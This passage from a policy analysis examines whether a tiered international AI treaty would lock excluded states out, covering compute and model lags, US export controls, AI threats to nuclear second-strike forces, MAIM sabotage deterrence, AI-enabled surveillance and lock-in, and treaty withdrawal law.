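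As users of AI, these countries are much better off. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a Chinese open-weight model, so a company in Bolivia can be less than a year behind the American frontier. It may also pay much less. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This access is the best current evidence for the diffusion view, but it depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their best models.

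### Who has the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than test scores. Five cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its sample and China about 15%. The sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, so these shares are rough. Oxford researchers found large AI data centres in only 32 countries, the New York Times reported in 2025.

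Money is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This is the ordinary loop that Leicht described, in which revenue pays for the next round of chips. The 80,000 Hours article also notes that companies find it hard to make money from models they give away. Free models therefore spread capability widely but leave the followers with less to spend on catching up.

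### Who uses AI

Two official reports examine whether AI will divide countries as industrialisation did. The White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026, a month after the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) released *The Next Great Divergence*. The White House report compares countries on investment, model performance and adoption. The UNDP report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, and on what countries need to use AI well, such as reliable electricity, internet access and skills. These measures of present use and readiness can't show whether AI has already made incomes diverge, which would take years to appear in national accounts.

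The figures in Microsoft's January 2026 report on AI adoption are easier to compare over time. The report estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI in each half of 2025.

| Region | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Difference | 9.8 points | 10.6 points |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.75 |

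Microsoft described the divide as widening, and it did in percentage points, but the ratio didn't change, and half a year is too short to establish a trend. Microsoft's report also ranked the United States 24th, at 28%, and the United Arab Emirates first, at 64%. This supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it, at least for basic use.

These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so a student who asks a chatbot a question once a month and a company that runs thousands of AI agents all day both count as adopters. But in Comin and Mestieri's historical study, the lasting differences between countries were in how intensively they used a technology.

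### What restriction has done so far

The closest any government has come to writing a tiered regime into law was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an American rule of January 2025. The United States and 18 close allies could get American AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though its government could negotiate for more. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models.

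On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips and would have lost sales, had campaigned against it. The administration did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm note. The episode shows that a leading state may abandon its own tiers when its companies want to sell to countries in the lower ones. Because the quotas never took effect, the episode is not evidence of what years of exclusion do to a country.

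The rule that replaced it mainly targets China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wants to stop companies in restricted countries from renting abroad the chips they can't import (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will give such a company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this can apply even to chips a data centre has already installed, if it later starts using them for such a customer.

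Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about two months. Epoch speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 125 times as much computation, which would take the same chips about 21 years. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a useful model of an older kind, but nowhere near enough to repeat what American companies were doing in 2025.

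The rule also now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not its main targets, because the chips might end up serving China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. A Brazilian data centre company must therefore wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not need.

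Early reports suggest that the restrictions are slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the model into 2027, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the rule had been in force for less than two weeks. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

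American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the amount distillers can extract by 90 to 99%. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot has responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models, though Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its earlier success. As long as several leaders sell similar models, a follower that loses access to one can turn to another. A regime that made the leaders apply the same controls would prevent that.

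Some advocates of tighter controls hope for a longer lead. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped both evasion of chip controls and distillation, they might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The lower end of that range is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress derived from computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such controls, and even the lead it describes would have to be defended continually.

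Washington has restricted access to particular models as well. A June 2026 order covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government later lifted part of it. Accounts of the order's scope differ, so it is weak evidence of how far a government would go in cutting off other countries. But it shows that access to a leader's models can change within weeks, for reasons foreign customers have no say in.

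China is also reportedly planning to limit exports of AI models. For most countries this could matter more than the American rules, since Chinese open-weight models are their main alternative to renting American ones. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses control of a model's copies once it publishes the weights, so a ban couldn't recall models already downloaded, but it would leave other countries with models that became more outdated each month.

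### Whether the lead is feeding itself

The case for permanence depends on the leaders' AI speeding up their own research faster than the results leak out. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report for Epoch, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. They attribute it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without starting a loop in which AI keeps accelerating AI research.

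AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI now leads. Such figures are easy to misread, because the share of work that AI does is different from the speed of the whole. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly, or about 56% of it at ten times human speed. This calculation leaves out the possibility that cheap AI labour lets a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped, which could increase the speedup, and the wait for computing power, which could reduce it.

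Anthropic has reported that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This finding is more informative than the share of work that AI leads because it concerns the pace directly, and Anthropic would have reason to advertise a larger effect. But a doubling is a high threshold, and a smaller acceleration could still compound if each generation of models added to it.

If a strong loop were already running inside the leading companies, followers should also be falling further behind. Instead, the lag AISI measured in hacking shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, which fits a negative value of Sytsma's λx, meaning that copying is stronger than self-reinforcement. However, copying may be hiding the loop. If American research speeds up and the results reach Chinese developers within months, everyone accelerates together and the lag hardly changes. The loop would become visible only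 after someone cut off the copying, which is roughly what the American government and companies began trying to do in the autumn of 2026.

The next two years of data should therefore be more informative than the last four. The table lists readings that would shift the balance between the two sides.

| What to watch | Would support a permanent lead | Would support catch-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag on private tests | Passes a year and keeps growing | Returns to about seven months despite the controls |
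| Pace at the frontier | Keeps rising as AI does more of the research | Levels off once reasoning models mature |
| Computing power | The 16-fold American advantage keeps multiplying | Chinese-made chips reduce it |
| Open-weight models | Chinese developers stop releasing their best work | New releases stay within a year of the frontier |
| Use in poorer countries | Intensive use by firms falls further behind | Firms there automate soon after those in rich countries |

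The measured lag can grow even if American progress doesn't speed up, for example if Moonshot's next flagship model arrives in mid-2027 instead of January. That delay would be evidence that restrictions can hold a follower back. Evidence of compounding would be that the leaders' pace of improvement kept increasing, even after accounting for the extra chips and researchers they had paid for.

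## Whether an AI lead can override deterrence and secure lasting control

If the leaders' pace kept increasing, they would become much richer than everyone else, but wealth alone might not let them control other states. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they still can't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses this example in an interview that he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave to 80,000 Hours. That gap is ten times Sytsma's hundredfold threshold, although he measured income per person.

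Nuclear weapons protect even a country this poor as long as it keeps a second-strike capability, which takes only a small force. In a chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a richer one.

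To override deterrence, an AI leader would have to destroy a rival's weapons before launch, intercept them afterwards, or block the launch order.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because an attacker has to find them first. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument that AI could change this. Pimpale thinks the cost of finding and tracking submarines protects them more than the physical limits on detection do. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers can detect one near the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones might then follow it. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do enough of the engineering to make large fleets of these satellites and drones affordable.

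Winter-Levy gives more weight to the physical obstacles to finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A navy can also broadcast recordings of a submarine to create false contacts, or sabotage sensors near its own coast. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

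Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and AI looks better suited to finding those. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software that sorted through them could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. The defender can respond cheaply and without advanced AI by putting netting over roads, building decoys, or driving the trucks faster. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI can also help the defender, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed or steering drones that imitate a submarine.

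An attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons at once. Suppose a defender has 100 dispersed launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time, or 90% of the time if the chance for each were 99.9%. Real errors would often be linked, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's system once might fool it everywhere.

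By the same arithmetic, Britain has much less protection, because it relies entirely on submarines and normally keeps one on patrol. An attacker would only have to find that boat and destroy the rest in port.

### Shooting down what survives

An attacker whose first strike missed a few weapons would need to intercept the missiles fired in retaliation. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, reports that the United States has only 44 interceptors for this, each about 55% accurate. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming missiles, and every shot was independent, at least one missile would get through about 37% of the time.

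Pimpale expects AI to help an attacker by changing the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side buying interceptors loses a spending contest. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the attacker's missile defences would cost less than the rival's missiles.

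That is a hundredfold cut. In the same article he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks demanding on his figures for two rocket companies, which spend roughly 50 to 70% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale has some grounds for optimism, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But the remaining costs also include welding, materials and launch operations, where AI helps less.

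He suggests that a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, though at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 missiles. That would not stop a full Russian attack, but it might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of Russia's other missiles. Modest improvements in both finding and intercepting weapons could therefore be more dangerous than a large improvement in either one alone.

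The other side would respond while missile defences were being built. It could add decoys, which usually cost less than the extra interceptors needed to deal with them, or deliver warheads without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that missile defences could not stop.

### Cutting the chain of command

A cyberattack on the networks that carry warnings and orders is the hardest route to assess. An attacker might not need to disable them for long, because even a short delay would give it time to destroy more weapons. But these networks are probably among the best protected that any government has. The American network includes more than 150 systems, and an attacker can't test its attack software on the real targets without appearing to have started a war.

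Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system based on AI, because newer weapons leave less time to respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) contrasts their argument with the more common view that automation would be highly dangerous.

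*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has reason to keep them closer to launch and to treat ambiguous warnings as real. Doubt alone can prompt these measures, which preserve deterrence but make accidental war more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its own deterrent. An AI lead could therefore make every state less safe, including the leader, without letting the leader dictate to the others.

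### How much confidence and time an attacker would need

A disarming strike has to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, concludes that a large technological lead might make such a strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and risk American cities on that basis.

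But some strategists think a state could benefit even if it weren't certain of destroying a rival's entire arsenal. This approach, called damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. Losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a leading state that could destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal might make more credible threats, even if it never attacked. Most academic theorists reply that the remaining 10% would still be devastating. How much damage a government would accept is a political question that better AI can't answer, and it may depend on who is in office.

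Timing could matter as much as confidence. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes military advantage with how quickly rivals adapt. If progress is very fast, a rival's forces could be exposed before it has time to respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites, but they might miss a large improvement in the software the leader uses to analyse data it already collects.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the necessary systems. A follower that stayed seven months behind would normally have similar AI long before the leader finished, and could use it to design countermeasures. But a treaty that held followers at a fixed capability level could create the lead his scenario requires. Russia would be especially exposed, because it has a large arsenal and little AI industry, and a tiered regime might well exclude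 it.

A treaty could try to prevent an AI lead from overriding nuclear deterrence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building controls into AI chips that could help a state prove that its AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts. An excluded nuclear power might accept a growing economic gap more readily if it had such a guarantee. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would agree to limits that benefited only the laggard.

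### States without nuclear weapons

The 184 members of the United Nations without nuclear weapons don't have this protection. Some of them rely on an ally's weapons, as Japan relies on those of the United States, but these can't protect them from the ally itself.

Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from opponents without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that once several states have advanced AI, AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can detect and hit them. An excluded state would gain this defensive advantage only if somebody sold it the systems.

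Military superiority does not guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These cases are encouraging for weaker states, but perhaps less than they seem. American voters turned against the wars partly because American soldiers were dying, and an occupier that relied on machines might be able to stay longer.

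Nuclear weapons also protect less than the debate about deterrence may suggest. They discourage invasion, but they don't get a country access to trade, chips or AI models. North Korea, for example, is fairly secure but extremely poor. A leading state could also weaken a nuclear-armed rival through a series of small steps, each too minor to be worth a nuclear war. A country like India might therefore keep its independence under a tiered regime while losing most of its influence abroad. Brazil or Indonesia would have no such guarantee, and might start to regret having renounced nuclear weapons if they feared the leading states enough.

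### Whether rivals would act first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would intervene before a lead became decisive. If one state seemed close to building superintelligence, the others would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. A state that expected this would not make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

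In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar prediction by examining the case for an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China has good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, which would be very difficult at that scale. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which would mean the race was dangerously close.

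Spying gives the follower another option. If it can steal the leader's work, the lead shrinks. If it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they assume that winning alone is worth little, since it could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. People who support a race disagree mostly about how much winning alone is worth. If it were worth 9.5, a state would have to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

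MAIM's critics doubt that the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop an opponent's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive particles from the air, but, as the Modern War Institute notes, an AI system that has begun to improve itself leaves no comparable evidence. Without such evidence, a government could attack too late or attack a project that was no threat.

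History also gives limited support to the idea that rivals would act in time. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but it was militarily stronger than both countries. MAIM would often require the weaker state to attack the stronger one and risk retaliation.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that MAIM is an attempt to make those threats more stable. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy. But deterrence will keep every state from gaining a decisive lead only if rivals notice the danger in time, have the means to stop it, and are willing to risk a war.

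Few excluded states have such means. Bolivia could not disable an American data centre, so it would benefit from MAIM only indirectly, if the United States and China deterred each other from racing ahead. A tiered regime could weaken even this protection, because two leaders who had agreed to share the frontier would have less reason to sabotage each other and could direct their threats at anyone who tried to join them.

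### What surveillance could add

A leader that overcame all these obstacles would still have to keep its position. Surveillance could help it do so by preventing some of the changes that usually end dominance.

One of those changes is the arrival of a new competitor. Detecting a competitor might not take much intrusion, at least while frontier AI requires huge data centres. AI could combine satellite images with records of chip sales, electricity use and where researchers have moved. A treaty's inspectors would give the leading states much of this information legally. Training methods that need less computing power would make a secret project much harder to spot, and the leading states might respond by demanding more access.

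A dominant regime also faces threats at home, mostly from insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders or change sides.

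East Germany shows that surveillance can do little without loyal enforcers. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees in a country of some 16 million people. The regime still collapsed in 1989, after Moscow declined to rescue it and its own officials chose not to fire on large crowds. AI could remove the need for loyal enforcers if it did their work as well as the surveillance. Katzke and Futerman worry that this could happen in the United States, where the few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

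AI might also remove the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes how a regime could store a detailed record of its goals in many places, use error correction to prevent the record from changing, and build institutions out of AI systems designed to pursue those goals. Such systems would not age or need heirs, and the regime could check each copy against the others and replace any that drifted. The paper argues that an institution like this could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it.

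William MacAskill makes a related argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), adding that technology might let rulers themselves live much longer, so that death would no longer limit how long one person's values could prevail.

However, a dictator's death in office has rarely ended the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But policy can change greatly even when the regime survives. China's ruling party stayed in power after Mao died in 1976, and within a few years it had begun to open the economy. AI that enforced a founder's wishes could prevent that kind of change too.

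The lock-in argument also depends on two large assumptions. The first is that someone will build AI whose goals reliably stay fixed, which no one yet knows how to do for very capable systems. The second is that the institution starts with overwhelming power, so the argument shows how dominance could last but not that any state will achieve it.

Restrictions can end when a leading state changes government, as the American chip quotas did in 2025. If the leading governments could no longer lose power, excluded states could no longer hope for restrictions to end in this way.

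### Facial recognition and protest in China

Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence for their suggestion that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The best evidence available is narrower and comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman of how local governments in China used facial recognition. It combines nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

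"AI-tocracy" found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the paper used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on some kinds of days than on others. Simply comparing heavy and light buyers would have been misleading, because the heavy buyers had more unrest to begin with. Weather that usually brought people out to protest produced less unrest in places that had previously bought more of the technology.

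The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including products for commercial customers. This is a small version of the feedback loop that critics fear, in which a government pays for tools that protect it and the spending improves the technology.

The study shows that facial recognition can reduce local protest in a state that was already firmly in control. It covers only a few years and provides little evidence about coups, which have removed far more authoritarian rulers than protests have. News reports also miss some unrest, particularly where the government censors them.

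These results give even less reason to expect control over other countries. Chinese police can act on a match because they have street cameras, official photographs of citizens, and officers nearby to make arrests. A foreign power would have none of these in Brazil unless it occupied the country or had a cooperative government there. It could sell the technology, and a later study by the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, especially when they faced unrest. But those sales mainly strengthen the buyer against its own citizens, and a government that no longer fears protests at home may even find it easier to refuse demands from abroad.

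## Whether withdrawal and renegotiation would keep their force

A state that couldn't keep up with the leaders might still leave the treaty or ask for better terms. The force of both remedies depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it could secure without the agreement. If Japan could build a frontier model within a year of leaving, the leaders would make some concessions to keep it in.

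Bargaining becomes difficult when a state's outside option is about to get worse, especially if signing the agreement would make it worse. A poor outside option alone doesn't prevent a bargain, since weak states often sign treaties and get something in return.

### Why a stronger state's promises fail

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of its answers is the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at Glance, explains that a declining state would gladly accept a rising rival's promise of restraint, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rival dominates. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

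*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down. Two sides divide a stream of benefits, and neither can commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys part of the stream. Bargaining fails if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

In an invented example, a leading state and a weaker state divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Both value the next period's benefit at 0.9 times this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If either state resists, each loses 0.5 and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. If the weaker state wins with probability p, resisting is worth 10p − 0.5 to it, or 3.5 when p = 0.40.

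Suppose the leader offers the weaker state the entire benefit this period in return for peace. Next period the leader will be stronger and will concede only what the weaker state could then get by resisting.

| Weaker state's chance next period | Value of resisting now | Value of accepting everything now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0 | Resist |

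The leader can keep the peace by making concessions if the weaker state's chance is about to fall slightly, but not if it will fall below about 0.33, a drop of roughly seven percentage points. The leader can give at most 1 today, and the weaker state has no reason to believe promises of more later.

This assumes that the leader will later take everything it can. Under Powell's more generous condition, the leader can promise the weaker state anything beyond what the leader could secure by fighting. The weaker state could then receive all that both sides save by avoiding the fight. Accepting would be worth 1.9 in the second case, still well below 3.5.

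### How a state can lose its leverage without a fight

Signing a tiered treaty also gives away a source of bargaining power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem using territory. A state that gives up land today may be weaker in tomorrow's negotiations, so one might expect it to fight rather than give up even a little.

Fearon finds that concessions that shift the military odds need not lead to war. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, the stronger state can use "salami tactics", demanding a little at a time and never enough to make war worthwhile for the weaker state. War becomes possible if a small concession changes the odds sharply, for example because it includes a mountain pass. Closing a national AI programme might also change the odds sharply, because the state would lose its engineers, chips and experience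 together.

With the numbers above, if each state's odds of winning a war match its share of the territory, the weaker state would lose half a percentage point per period. If it started with 40%, it would have nothing left after 80 periods, even though fighting would never have been the better choice.

The result changes if territory affects the odds less. If ten points of territory change the odds by only five, the weaker state's share settles at 40% wherever it started. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect, since a small arsenal that can survive an attack deters almost as well as a large one. If territory affects the odds more than in the basic example, the smaller state loses nearly everything. An excluded state therefore needs to know both how far behind it would be and how much bargaining power second-best AI would give it.

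The speed of the decline also matters. If the weaker state's chance in the first example instead fell from 0.40 to 0.05 in equal steps over fifteen years, with a new bargain each year, the leader could secure agreement throughout. It would have to give the weaker state about 56% of the benefit in the first year, 23% in the fifteenth, and nothing after that. The leader would break no promise and the weaker state would never regret an individual deal, but the weaker state would still end up with no leverage. So the critics could be right that renegotiation would lose its force but wrong that no prudent government would sign.

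### Refusing to join instead of going to war

In these models, resisting usually means war, but Powell's condition applies to any inefficient way of locking in a share. For example, a political faction may protect a policy from future opponents by giving control of it to officials insulated from political control, even though this makes the policy less effective. Similarly, a state that refuses a tiered treaty keeps its own AI programme and accepts worse systems, lost access and perhaps sanctions, because the programme is harder to take away than a promise. Its p is then the share of AI's future benefits that it could secure outside the treaty.

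Refusing to join a treaty is only loosely analogous to going to war in the model, because a war settles the division at today's odds and a refusal leaves it open. If the leaders would pull away with or without a treaty, a state that refuses keeps declining outside it. Bolivia is in this position and might as well sign for whatever it can get. Refusal makes more sense for France, South Korea or India, which have AI developers that a treaty might shut down. A state that refuses can also join later, probably on worse terms, whereas the loser of a war in the model has no second chance.

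The model also takes the change in power as given, although the leaders could negotiate over it. Political Violence at a Glance discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the shifts most likely to cause war come from deliberate military investments. A state can forgo or slow these investments. In the example, a ceiling that kept the weaker state's chance at 0.35 instead of letting it fall to 0.05 would make a bargain possible without any promise about how to divide the later benefits. But the ceiling would itself be a promise, and it would work only if the leaders could not break it quickly.

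### What a right to withdraw is worth

Finke had little precedent for saying when an AI agreement should end. He recommends one that would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

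Finke envisions a computing limit that binds all signatories, including the United States and China. In a tiered regime, the same clauses would affect states less equally. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and would suit any state with engineers and chips ready to use.

The withdrawal clause would be much less useful to a state that had dismantled its capacity. If the state had to obey the treaty until the notice expired, it could start building only in the fifth month. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so even at that pace training could begin only after about eight. Finke reports that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, for a total of 16. Both totals depend on the state being able to buy the chips at once, even though the leaders would have had four months' warning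 to block the sale. A state that still had a large data centre for running models could begin training as soon as the notice expired. North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty worked for the same reason, since it left with a reactor and plutonium.

Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because an outsider might develop frontier AI. If no outsider could, he would leave it out, partly because states' use of withdrawal clauses has been controversial. Leaving would then be difficult under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets default rules for treaties. Its Article 56 lets a party withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But Finke recognises that members with too little freedom are more likely to cheat.

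A fixed term gives excluded states more leverage than a right to leave, because the leaders have to ask for their consent again when it ends. The nuclear treaty's non-nuclear members gave up this leverage in 1995. An early review would also help because, in Sytsma's simulation, late intervention rarely worked once AI progress reinforced itself. But expiry helps an excluded state only if the leaders still want its restraint. If that state couldn't build anything that worried them, they would lose little by letting the treaty lapse.

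The Washington Naval Treaty had a stronger exit clause. Notice from one member ended the treaty for all of them, so when Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits on Britain and the United States also expired at the end of 1936. In an AI treaty that licensed a few leaders, such a clause would let one excluded state release all the others from their restrictions, so the leaders would have to take even a weak state's threat to withdraw seriously. They would probably refuse to give this power to a single state such as Bolivia, but they might give it to a third of the excluded states acting together. The clause would be more dangerous in a treaty with a common ceiling, because it would release the leaders from their limits as well.

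### When circumstances change

A government with no right to withdraw might argue that the world had changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the change is fundamental and the parties didn't foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

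A widening AI gap would probably not qualify as a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a legal ground for leaving a treaty. Critics are already predicting the gap, so a government that signed could hardly call it unforeseen. After fifteen years it would still be obliged not to build frontier AI, though obeying might mean giving up far more. In a 1973 case about Iceland's fishing limits, the International Court of Justice said that a change must make performance essentially different from what the state had undertaken. An excluded state could argue that giving up one product is essentially different from giving up most of its future growth. That is probably its best argument, but the court has applied this test strictly.

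Hungary, for example, tried to escape a 1977 treaty under which it and Czechoslovakia would build dams on the Danube. It pointed to the end of communism, the project's worsening economics and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the court rejected the argument, partly because such knowledge was not completely unforeseen and the treaty had ways to take it into account.

Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would meet the test, but thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the signatories have. That case would mainly help the leaders, who could start racing again at once. Excluded states would do better to have the treaty itself address a widening gap, for instance by requiring a review if their access fell more than a year behind the frontier. Even then, they would need some way to make the leaders attend the review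 in good faith.

### What an excluded state could hold from the start

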